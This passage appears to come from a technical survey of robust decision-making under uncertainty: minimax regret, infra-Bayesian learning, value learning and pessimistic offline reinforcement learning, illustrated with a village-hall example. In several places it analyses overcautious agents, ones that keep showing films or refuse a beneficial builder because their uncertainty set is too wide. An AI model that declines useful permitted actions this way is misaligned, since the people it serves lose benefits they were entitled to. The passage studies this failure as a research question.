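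Their algorithm works in rounds to find the policy with the smallest such regret. It first finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions and rival policies. It then searches for the reward function and rival that make this policy look worst, adds them to the list, and repeats until it can't find anything worse. This search is slow, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

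The agent can narrow the bounds on a reward by asking whether it is at least b, where b is halfway between the current bounds. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to choose which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest interval, and the other also considers how often the agent's current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, would collect that reward. They tested each method with both minimax regret and maximin on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered the questions from a known true reward function.

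Minimax regret combined with the second method performed best. It reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward, and found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. Except at the very start, it even achieved a better worst-case value than the agents that maximised worst-case value, because it asked more useful questions.

At the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. When the regret agent always asked about the widest interval, it reduced this to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. So the total width of a set can be a poor guide to how much regret its uncertainty causes. For example, an agent that knows the villagers don't object to building work doesn't need to know what colour they would like the walls.

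A second test involved allocating computing resources between two servers, with 90 states, ten actions and 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The agent asked about 106.5 combinations on average, or 12%, whereas the questions chosen with maximin covered just over 68%. However, the simulated users never made mistakes, as real villagers sometimes would, and all the rewards were already on one numerical scale.

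Worst-case regret is also hard to minimise. According to *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026), Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. By contrast, Regan and Boutilier's maximin calculation needed only a pair of linear programs.

### Regret over inferred rewards

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied minimax regret to rewards that an agent infers from an expert's demonstrations. They keep every reward function under which the expert comes within a certain margin of the best policy, whereas most methods pick only the one that fits best. The margin therefore determines how wide the set is. They then train one policy to do well while using a second policy and a search over the set to find the reward function that gives the first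 policy its largest regret.

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable for the task under two conditions. The set must contain reward functions that rank acceptable policies above unacceptable ones, and some policy must have low regret across the whole set. A wider margin makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. They suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it based on the results, which is only possible if someone can safely observe failures.

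In maze tasks where the agent saw only a small area in front of it, the regret-based method learned good policies from ten demonstrations, and in some tests from one, with less practice than standard methods needed. It also did better than they did when the test maze's layout differed from the one in the demonstrations. In four simulated robot tasks without further exploration, it beat an existing method in three, for example raising the score from 81 to 93 for a running robot, and matched it in the fourth. The comparisons were with methods that don't use a set of rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from regret and how much maximin over the same set would have achieved.

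*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. In its example, a mouse learns to go to the corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. The paper proves that training for average reward can leave this mistake uncorrected if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, while training for minimax regret can't, provided the training comes close enough to its objective. In experiments, regret-based methods made the mistake less often but didn't eliminate it. Maximin can fail here when even the best policy does badly in some mazes, because those mazes determine the worst case whether or not the mouse has learned the right goal. However, the uncertainty in this work is about the maze, and the training signal always rewards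 the true goal.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, allowed both the rewards and the workings of the environment to vary. They note that adding a possibility to the set can never reduce the minimax regret. In the village, adding H4 raises it from 6 to 10. They let the agent prepare several policies and choose among them once it knows which possibility is true. Going from one policy to two gave the largest improvement in every benchmark, often bringing regret close to zero. Two plans would also be enough for the village, since the overhaul is best under H1 and H2 and leaving the hall alone is best under H3 and H4. But the agent would have to find out which pair contains the true hypothesis before work began.

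## How infra-Bayesian agents learn which set to use

The maximin agent in the village has one credal set, and somebody has to choose its width. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold many candidate sets of different widths and learn from experience which ones it can rely on. This works well if the agent can see how much reward it gets. Learning is harder when the sets are about human values, because the agent may never observe evidence of a mistake about them.

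### Robust bandits

Suppose the agent also runs the hall's Saturday evenings. Each week it puts on a dance or a film, and its reward is the evening's takings, scaled from 0 to 10. It can't predict who will come, because that depends on the weather, the football and much else. But it may still be able to learn that dances bring in at least 7 on average.

Kosoy and Pathak study problems like this under the name of robust bandits. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every action x, and the learner starts with a whole class of hypotheses. An adversary secretly picks the true one, h*, and each round then has four steps:

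1. The learner picks an action x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows from the start.

The adversary can pick a different distribution every time and can react to everything the learner has done. Under a hypothesis h, action x therefore guarantees

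vₕ(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected value of r(x, y) under P.

The maximin value Vₕ is the highest vₕ(x) that any action offers. If V* is the maximin value of the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over T rounds is

R = T·V* − expected total reward.

So the benchmark is an agent that knows h* but not what the adversary will do. The regret in the village table instead compares an option with the best one under each hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy use their benchmark because the usual one, the best action in hindsight, is stronger, and for some problems regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

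### Several hypotheses can be true at once

An agent might have two hypotheses about what films and dances bring in on Saturday evenings. Under both, films bring in at least 4 on average. Dances could bring in anything under the wide hypothesis, but average at least 7 under the narrow one. The maximin value is therefore 4 under the wide hypothesis and 7 under the narrow one. If dances do average at least 7 whatever the adversary does, both hypotheses are true, because the wide sets contain everything in the narrow ones.

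Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in its class will get an average reward that roughly matches or exceeds the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. Here that value is 7, so including the wide hypothesis does no harm. If dances sometimes do badly and only the wide hypothesis is true, the learner still gets about 4, so nobody has to choose between the two widths beforehand.

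Adding H4, a frightening possibility, to the village's credal set lowered the worst case of every intervention. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead treat such a possibility as a separate hypothesis with its own benchmark, and the better guarantee still holds if the narrower hypothesis is true.

Learning is slower as a result, but the slowdown can be modest for a finite class of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's method for predicting outcomes has an error bound of ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of hypotheses and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 hypotheses and a δ of 1%, the bound is 12.2. Doubling the number of hypotheses raises it to 12.9.

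The method imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall well outside the hypothesis's sets. The method sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep making money, so the forecasts end up close to the sets of every true hypothesis.

One more bettor makes money whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is always 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, and without the extra bettor the market might never correct it.

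A second algorithm uses the forecasts to choose actions that either earn nearly the guaranteed reward or help distinguish the hypotheses. It drops a hypothesis once the forecasts are too far from that hypothesis's sets. A run of good dances never counts against the wide hypothesis, because that hypothesis also allows good dances.

### The class needs a useful coarsening of the truth

All this assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis. On the Alignment Forum, a commenter asked Kosoy how an agent could justify putting probabilities on its hypotheses if the truth lies outside them. Kosoy replied that the class probably still contains a non-trivial coarsening of the truth, meaning a set that includes the true behaviour without describing it exactly. The narrow hypothesis about dances is an example, because it can be true even though it leaves out the weather and the football. Kosoy suggested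 starting with a prior over exact hypotheses that favours simpler ones. These hypotheses are too many and too complex to compute with, so each would be replaced with a manageable set that contains it.

The word "non-trivial" matters because the set of all distributions is always true but guarantees only the lowest possible takings. If the class contains the wide hypothesis about dances but not the narrow one, the learner can show films forever, earn 4 a week and have no regret by this definition, even if dances would always have brought in 7. The regret bound doesn't detect this overcaution. A designer no longer has to commit to one width, but still has to supply at least one hypothesis that is wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful.

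### How fast and at what cost

Appel and Kosoy prove that, in two settings, an agent can keep its regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One is the robust linear bandit, in which a hypothesis restricts the outcome distributions by linear equations. Their bound there is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas an earlier bound grew with the square of that dimension.

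The other setting is reinforcement learning over T episodes of L steps each, with S states and A actions. For every state and action, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions over what happens next. If the rewards satisfy a boundedness condition, the regret is at most about L√(S³AT). An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, while √T is 1,000. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, however, so it is an improvement only when there are enough episodes.

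These algorithms may take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak looked for cases that a computer can handle in polynomial time, and found that small changes to the problem make a large difference:

| Possible actions | Possible outcomes | Constraints on the average outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, regret about √T |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, regret about √T |
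| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Polytope, even a cube | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Outcome's coefficients vary with the action | NP-hard |

In the first case, the constraints must also not be close to tangent to the ball of outcomes. No learner can improve on √T in this case except by logarithmic factors.

In the three hard cases, planning is hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. The learner must still find the action with the best guarantee, and for some hypotheses this amounts to splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, a standard NP-hard problem. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. The freedom to hold many sets of any shape is therefore partly theoretical, and a designer who wants a fast learner has to restrict the sets a good deal.

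The simpler of the two algorithms starts with a set that is too narrow and widens it. The learner keeps a region, tiny at first, of combinations of action and average outcome that it treats as possible. If some action has no outcome in the region, the learner tries that action to find out more. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case within the region and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. If not, the action has yielded about as much reward as the learner predicted.

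Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so few enlargements are needed. Because the loss in each block is also limited, the regret is about T^(2/3). The faster algorithm, whose regret is about √T, penalises outcomes outside the region instead of ignoring them, and ends a block as soon as the results look wrong. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

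Starting with a narrow set is sensible when mistakes are tolerable and visible. It would be a bad way to handle the hall's old interior, because an agent that began with H1 and H2 would add H3 only after overhauling the hall, and only if it could observe some sign of the villagers' loss.

### When outcomes don't show the reward

The agent can count the takings on Saturday evenings, but *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents that care about things they don't perceive, like a donor in Dominica who pays to save somebody from malaria in Africa and never sees the result. In one of its examples, the agent has two possible actions and makes the same observation whichever it takes. The first action is right under one hypothesis and the second is right under the other, so no agent can learn which to take.

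Suppose the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. An agent that takes the first action a fraction x of the time loses an average of 1 − x per round under the first hypothesis and x under the second. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, so the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/2, rather than growing like √T. More data doesn't help, even though this example, unlike the village, contains no traps.

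Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen, removes the regret only by changing the benchmark. With even odds, both actions are then worth a half, and the agent has no regret whatever it does. But the agent is now being compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of how the world works and no more knowledge of the reward than the agent has. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that a guarantee about the substitute doesn't imply one about the original utility function. Similarly, if a designer told the agent to maximise the villagers' scores in a survey, the theorems would apply only to those scores.

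*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* recovers a regret bound by requiring that some experiment can estimate the reward. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of, but it has to experiment with a ball to learn which metal is heavier. The bound also assumes that experiments take a limited time on average and that there are no traps. Experiments can do damage. In another example, an agent shapes scrap metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look ruins the shape, so the agent has to work without looking most of the time.

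In the village, the obvious experiment is to ask people, but the agent can use their answers to estimate the value of an overhaul only if it already knows how answers relate to values. It can't learn that relation from behaviour alone.

### Putting human values into the environment

Roger Dearnaley, who started the forum discussion about infra-Bayesianism and value learning, proposed treating people's values as part of the unknown environment. The adversary, whom infra-Bayesians call Murphy, would choose the most pessimistic account of those values that was still viable, and evidence would gradually reduce Murphy's choices.

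One commenter replied that infra-Bayesianism is useful in theory, because it shows how much an agent can learn when the truth is outside its hypotheses, but could be much improved as a practical guide. The commenter also saw a problem for any plan in which people check what the AI has learned about their values. The utility function that leads to good behaviour depends on how the agent makes decisions, so one that suits an agent that plans for the worst case may look strange to humans.

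As an example of what this could mean, suppose the villagers would happily hire a builder whose work will be worth 10 if it goes well and −5 if it goes badly. An agent with no idea of the odds assumes the work will go badly, so it hires the builder only if its utility function ranks a botched job above no job, a ranking the villagers would rightly say isn't theirs.

Dearnaley answered that a value learner should end up with people's own utility function, apart from its zero point and unit, and that this ought to make sense to them. That seems right as an aim, but an agent with the right utility function will still refuse the builder if its set is very wide, because accurate values don't make up for too much pessimism about facts. Dearnaley also found Murphy too pessimistic, since chance sometimes brings good luck, and suggested that unknown laws might restrict what Murphy can do. An infra-Bayesian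 learner can benefit from such laws if its hypothesis class includes one that describes them and the reward is observable.

### Is it worth finding out what people value?

It was also Dearnaley who wondered whether such an agent would see any point in researching human values. In the village, the answer depended on how wide the set was. For a more general answer, we can calculate how much perfect information adds to the agent's guarantee. With no restriction on the weights, an agent that must act without knowing the true hypothesis can guarantee

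max over a of minᵢ uᵢ(a).

If it learns the true hypothesis first, it can choose the best action for that hypothesis, so its guarantee becomes

minᵢ of max over a of uᵢ(a).

The second number is never lower than the first. For any action a and hypothesis i, uᵢ(a) is at most the value of the best action under i. Taking the minimum over i on both sides shows that no single action's guarantee exceeds the second number. The difference between the two numbers is the most utility that a maximin agent should give up for the information.

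Suppose there is an empty plot next to the hall. Under H5, the villagers want a garden there and would hate a car park. Under H6, it's the other way round. Under H7, they would hate any change.

| Option | H5 | H6 | H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Car park | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Leave empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best available | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With only H5 and H6, the agent can guarantee 0 by leaving the plot empty. Tossing a coin between the garden and the car park gives the same guarantee. If the agent learns the truth first, it can guarantee 10, because Murphy can choose which hypothesis is true but can't stop the agent from then giving the villagers what they want. So the agent should ask the villagers as long as asking reduces its utility by less than 10.

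Adding H7 reduces the gain to zero, as adding H3 did for the hall. The agent may now learn that it should leave the plot empty, but it could have left the plot empty without asking. Dearnaley's worry is therefore justified when all the weight can go on a hypothesis under which every intervention is bad.

As with the hall, limiting the weight makes asking worthwhile again. If the best guess splits the probability between H5 and H6, the information is worth 5 even at a contamination share of 50%.

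Another solution is to treat H5, H6 and H7 as separate hypotheses in a class instead of putting them in one set. Suppose there are many such plots, the same hypothesis is true for all of them, and the villagers answer questions truthfully. The single set has a maximin value of 0, so an agent that leaves every plot empty has no regret. As separate hypotheses, they have maximin values of 10, 10 and 0. To have low regret on all three, the agent must average nearly 10 under H5 and under H6, and it can do that only by finding out which hypothesis is true.

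Minimax regret also favours asking when there is just one plot. Without information, the agent's largest regret is at least 10 whatever it does, and with free information it is zero. How willing an agent is to ask about values therefore depends on both which hypotheses its designer includes and how the designer arranges them.

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* suggests a voting rule under which learning about the user's utility function can only help. The voters are the user's possible utility functions, weighted by their prior probabilities, and the candidates are policies. In the paper's example, Bob, a robot, is buying fruit for Ann without knowing which kind she likes best. His best choice is a gift box, which has a two-thirds chance of beating any other single purchase. If he could ask Ann first, buying ten of her favourite would win.

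The rule compares policies only within one utility function at a time, so it needs no common unit. It also ignores the size of any loss. In the village, the overhaul is best under H1 and H2, so it wins whenever the probability of H3 is below one half, even though the villagers would lose 90 if H3 were true.

### Averaging over possible users

Kosoy's own plan for value learning averages over the user's possible values instead of taking the worst case over them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a design called Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation, for an AI that would infer its user's goals and pursue them better than the user could. The design is still informal. For every hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies the agents in it, picks out the user and infers that user's utility function. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one.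 It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, using the utility function it inferred for the user in each hypothesis.

In the simplest version, ambiguity about values becomes ordinary probability. Far-fetched hypotheses like H4 can't dominate the agent's decisions, but the agent also has no extra protection if the prior gives H3 too little weight. The utilities of different possible users also need a common unit.

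Kosoy thinks this is probably not the best way to combine preferences and suggests a further step, in which all the possible users bargain, with the first policy as the fallback if they can't agree. Kosoy proposes Nash bargaining, which chooses the outcome with the largest product of the users' gains over the fallback. Multiplying one user's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged, so this step needs no common unit of utility, although the fallback still depends on one.

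Bargaining wouldn't save the old interior if the hall were the only thing at stake. With H3 at 0.1%, the fallback is to overhaul the hall. Switching to the repair would gain 89 for a user with H3's values, who treasures the interior, but it would lose 6 for a user with H1's values and 1 for a user with H2's, so those two would refuse. To get their agreement, the H3 user would have to give up something else that the other two want more.

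## How conservative offline reinforcement learning sets its pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, and its developers then deploy the finished policy. The agent can't correct a set of the wrong width by acting and watching the results, as other agents sometimes can. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism as the field's dominant design principle and attributes it to the lack of any plan to correct the policy through later interaction. Researchers have therefore had to decide how pessimistic an agent should be about actions that the record barely covers, which is mathematically very close to choosing the width of a credal set.

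### Why rarely tried actions look too good

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a slot machine to illustrate the basic problem. The agent estimates each arm's value by its average reward in the record and pulls the arm with the highest average. Each average is unbiased, but the agent tends to pick an arm whose average is too high by luck, and luck matters most for arms with few trials.

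Suppose there are ten arms, all worth 0, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. The record contains 100 pulls of each of the first nine arms and one pull of the tenth. The agent picks the tenth arm about 44% of the time, and when it does, it overestimates its value by about 0.9 on average.

The problem is worse in tasks with many steps. The estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action later, so errors spread back to earlier steps. An agent that could try the overrated action would soon get less reward than predicted and lower its estimate.

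### A penalty is a worst case

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by a lower bound on its value. Suppose an option with features φ has the reward φ·θ, where θ is a list of unknown weights. The record gives an estimate θ̂ and a matrix Λ, which is the sum of φφᵀ over all past trials, usually with a small multiple of the identity matrix added. Now consider every θ in the ellipsoid

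(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ b².

The ellipsoid is long in directions with little data and short in directions with a lot. We can write any θ in it as θ̂ + Λ^(−1/2)v, where the length of v is at most b. The reward is then φ·θ̂ + (Λ^(−1/2)φ)·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can't fall below −b times the length of Λ^(−1/2)φ, and it reaches that value when v points in the opposite direction to Λ^(−1/2)φ. Therefore

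min φ·θ = φ·θ̂ − b√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The left side is a worst case over a closed convex set of reward functions. The right side is the estimate minus a penalty, used by Jin and colleagues, of b times the uncertainty in the direction φ. So an agent that subtracts this penalty follows the maximin rule, and b is the width of its set. If b is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true weights with a stated probability, the ellipsoid is a confidence set.

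When every option has its own separate feature, Λ simply contains the number of trials of each option, and the penalty is b divided by the square root of that number. Suppose the village hall has a log of past Saturdays. Films filled 70% of the seats on average over 400 evenings, and quiz nights filled 90% over 4. The worst-case values are

- films: 0.70 − b/√400 = 0.70 − 0.05b
- quiz nights: 0.90 − b/√4 = 0.90 − 0.5b.

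The agent prefers quiz nights if b is below about 0.44 (0.20/0.45) and films if b is higher. If the log had 16 quiz nights instead of 4, with the same average, the agent would switch at b = 1, and with 100 quiz nights it would switch at b = 4. The width therefore matters less as the record grows, unlike the width of a contamination set rebuilt around each new posterior.

Adding the identity matrix to Λ has the same effect as adding one trial to every count, so an untried option gets a penalty of b instead of an infinite one. That finite penalty is an assumption about how bad untried options can be, and nothing in the record supports it.

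### What the pessimism theorem guarantees

Jin and colleagues apply the penalty to tasks with H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action, including the value already calculated for the steps that follow. It subtracts the penalty from each estimate, limits the result to the range of possible values, and picks the action with the highest result.

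The theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, with probability at least 1 − ξ. With that probability, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties the best policy would incur along its path.

The proof is short when there is only one step. The agent chooses the option with the highest lower bound, so the chosen option's true value is at least the best option's lower bound. The best option's true value exceeds that bound by at most twice that option's penalty, so penalties on the other options don't affect the limit on the agent's loss. The agent loses at most 0.1b if films are really the best choice for the hall, however few quiz nights are in the log, but it may lose as much as b if quiz nights are best.

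The theorem requires rewards and transitions recorded in the same environment in which the agent will act, but the record doesn't have to cover every action well. When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a factor that depends on d and H.

The required b is another matter. With K episodes in the record, Jin and colleagues set it to

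b = c·d·H·√ln(2dHK/ξ),

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With 10 features, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and a ξ of 5%, this is about 800c. If c were 1, a feature vector of length one that occurred in every episode would still get a penalty of about 25, although the total reward can't exceed 20. An agent that took this b literally would treat a thoroughly familiar action as possibly worthless.

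Penalties that depend only on counts are often larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the usual version "overly pessimistic" and describes one that also depends on the variance of the outcomes. If film attendance barely changed from week to week, the agent could be nearly as sure of the average after far fewer than 400 evenings. But four quiz nights are too few to estimate a variance with much confidence.

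### Conservative Q-Learning

Large neural networks don't provide simple counts, and a trustworthy Λ is hard to obtain. A natural substitute is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail badly. On one record of a simulated hopping robot, the lowest estimate from 20 networks overstated the value of the learned policy by about 24,000, and on another by 885,000. Taking the lowest estimate doesn't remove an error that all the networks share, just as using both H1 and H2 didn't remove their shared error about the overhaul.

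Conservative Q-Learning instead changes how the agent trains a single value network. Ordinary training reduces the error in predicting rewards and later values. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to this error. They take the average estimated value of actions drawn from a distribution that favours high estimates, subtract the average for actions in the record, and multiply the difference by α. Training therefore lowers the estimates of attractive but unfamiliar actions and raises those of familiar ones.

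In the simplest version, with one step and no neural network, the value of a policy π falls by

α Σ π(a)[π(a)/π̂(a) − 1],

where π̂(a) is action a's share of the record. This is zero if the policy copies the record and large if it relies on actions that are rare there. In the hall's log, films make up 99% of the evenings and quiz nights 1%. At an α of 0.001, the best policy holds a quiz on 99% of Saturdays, at 0.01 on about 11%, and at 0.1 on about 2%.

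This penalty is also a kind of worst case. Suppose an opponent can change the reward of each action by δ(a) but has to pay for it. Then

min over δ of Σ π(a)δ(a) + Σ π̂(a)δ(a)²/(4α) = −α Σ π(a)²/π̂(a),

which is the effect of the penalty apart from a constant. The opponent pays little to lower the reward of an action that is rare in the record, and a larger α makes every change cheaper. As in the formula for combining reward models, the set has no fixed boundary, and α does the work of a radius.

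Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough, and that the α required falls as the dataset grows. In their tests on three datasets, the estimates were too low by 7 to 43. A stricter version, which aims for a lower bound on the value of every action, was too low by 23 to 157. So bounding the value of each action requires much more pessimism than bounding the value of the policy as a whole.

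In practice, nobody uses the theorem to set α. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues fixed α at 4 when the agent had 1% of the available data and at 1 when it had 10%, which at least follows the direction of the theory. For simulated robots, they adjusted α automatically during training. It rises when the difference between the two averages exceeds a budget τ and falls towards zero otherwise. This did better than a fixed α of 5, and drastically better on difficult mazes. But τ must then be chosen instead of α, and they set it to 10 for walking and running robots and to 5 for a robotic hand and for kitchen tasks.

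The method is still in use. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) applies it to a healthcare task because deploying untrained agents to collect data there would be unacceptable, and also describes α as the degree of conservatism. Other work, such as *UNIQ* (2026), aims to adapt the degree of conservatism to the data. *UNIQ* uses conformal calibration, a statistical technique that sets error margins from the size of past errors.

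### Is pessimism really the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether theory supports pessimism at all. They consider rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average reward + s/√n,

where n is the number of trials of that option. A negative s gives the pessimistic rule from the hall example, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive s gives an optimistic rule that favours unfamiliar options.

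They prove that no rule can have a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of times the least tried option was tried. They also prove that every rule with s between −b and b, where b is the usual width of a confidence interval, comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit and is therefore nearly minimax optimal. For the hall, the limit depends on the four quiz nights, and making the rule more cautious or bolder can't make up for the missing evidence.

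Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is nearly as good as possible in every individual case. Their proof uses two mirror-image situations, each with a different best option. A rule that leans towards one option does very well in one situation and badly in the other, and a rule that leans neither way does far worse in each situation than a rule that leans towards the best option there.

One argument that still favours pessimism applies when a randomly chosen set of the options has a great many trials and the rest have one each. The pessimistic rule does well if the set contains at least one good option. The optimistic rule will usually pick an option outside the set, so it does well only if the set contains every bad option. With four options, two of them well tried, the bound on regret is lower for the pessimistic rule in at least 83% of selections. With ten options, five of them well tried,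 the figure is at least 99.6%. With only two options, as in the hall's log, it is at most 50%. These percentages are based on bounds, not actual regrets, but simulations showed the same pattern.

The other argument is that the pessimistic rule's regret is at most a modest multiple of the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, while the regret of the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily many times larger than that difficulty. Pessimism therefore suits a record that covers the best option well, such as one produced by competent people. If the hall's committee showed 400 films because they knew their audience, the agent should probably stay with films. But a pessimistic agent will also stay with films if the committee showed them only because nobody had thought of a quiz, and so will repeat the oversight.

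*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends pessimism to objectives such as conditional value at risk, with a guarantee that requires the record to cover only the best policy. A similar choice arises when a policy would take an action that never occurs in the record for a given situation, because the method has to fill in the missing outcome. Filling in the worst possible outcome favours policies close to past behaviour, while filling in the best favours exploration. The paper notes that this choice makes little difference to the theoretical guarantees, so a designer needs another reason to prefer one.

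### Relative pessimism

The rules so far are designed to find a policy with a high lower bound on its value. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead seek a high lower bound on the policy's advantage over a baseline, the policy that collected the data.

The method trains two networks, a critic and an agent, against each other. The critic looks for a value function that makes the agent's policy compare as badly as possible with the data-collecting policy. A larger value of the parameter β forces this function to fit the recorded rewards and transitions more closely, which makes the method less pessimistic. The agent then looks for the policy that does best against the critic. It can always secure an advantage of at least zero by copying the data-collecting policy, which has an advantage of exactly zero over itself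 whatever the critic does.

The resulting policy is therefore at least as good as the data-collecting policy for every β ≥ 0, under the idealised conditions that the agent can represent the data-collecting policy and the critic can represent the true values. With finite data there is also a small error, which disappears as the number of records grows, provided β grows more slowly than that number.

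In the hall, the worst-case advantage of a quiz over a film is 0.20 − b√(1/400 + 1/4), which is positive only if b is below about 0.40. If b is higher, the agent carries on as before, with a quiz about once in a hundred Saturdays. Under the guarantee, a set that is too wide can make the agent miss an improvement but can't make it do worse than past behaviour. The guarantee offers no such protection when the set is so narrow that it excludes the truth.

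Cheng and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a set of benchmark records from simulated robots. On one hopping task, it beat the data-collecting policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of values. The table shows scores on some of the records, scaled so that an expert scores about 100.

| Record | Data-collecting policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism | Conservative Q-Learning |
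|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 |

On the two records labelled "medium and expert", absolute pessimism did worse than the policy that produced the data, even with a well-chosen β. The relative guarantee also failed in the last row, where none of the methods matched the human demonstrators. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their agent couldn't represent what the humans were doing. This is worrying for anybody who wants an agent to fall back on human behaviour, because the agent can only do that if it can copy the behaviour.

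### Learning offline without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty and let the agent keep adapting after deployment. Their first example is a two-armed slot machine. The record covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time, and the agent then gets 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the first arm. Their Bayesian agent maximises its average reward over many models that fit the record, so it tries the second arm briefly and keeps whichever seems better. It loses a little reward if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

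The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment. Each imagined run uses one model throughout, and the agent's choices can depend on all its observations so far, so it learns to infer which model it is in.

Without a penalty, the agent needs another way to avoid overestimation, and NEUBAY uses unusually long imagined runs. It values an action by adding the rewards the model predicts over the run to the agent's own estimate of everything afterwards. The worst overestimates come from that final estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. However, long runs can drift far from reality, so NEUBAY stops a run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Uncertainty therefore still restrains the agent, though it no longer lowers the estimated reward.

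NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method and 61.6 for Conservative Q-Learning. On a second suite of such tasks, with narrower datasets, NEUBAY scored 64.7 and the best method scored 73.3. In mazes, it scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other method that also learns a model. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7, and the improvement was statistically significant on 3.

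The pattern fits the slot machine example fairly well. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 poor records and on 5 of 7 records with middling quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with middling quality and narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues also added a penalty and left the rest of the design unchanged. A small penalty barely changed the average walking and running score, from 80.1 to 80.4, while a heavy one lowered it to 57.4. But no single degree of pessimism suits every record. On one hopping record, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

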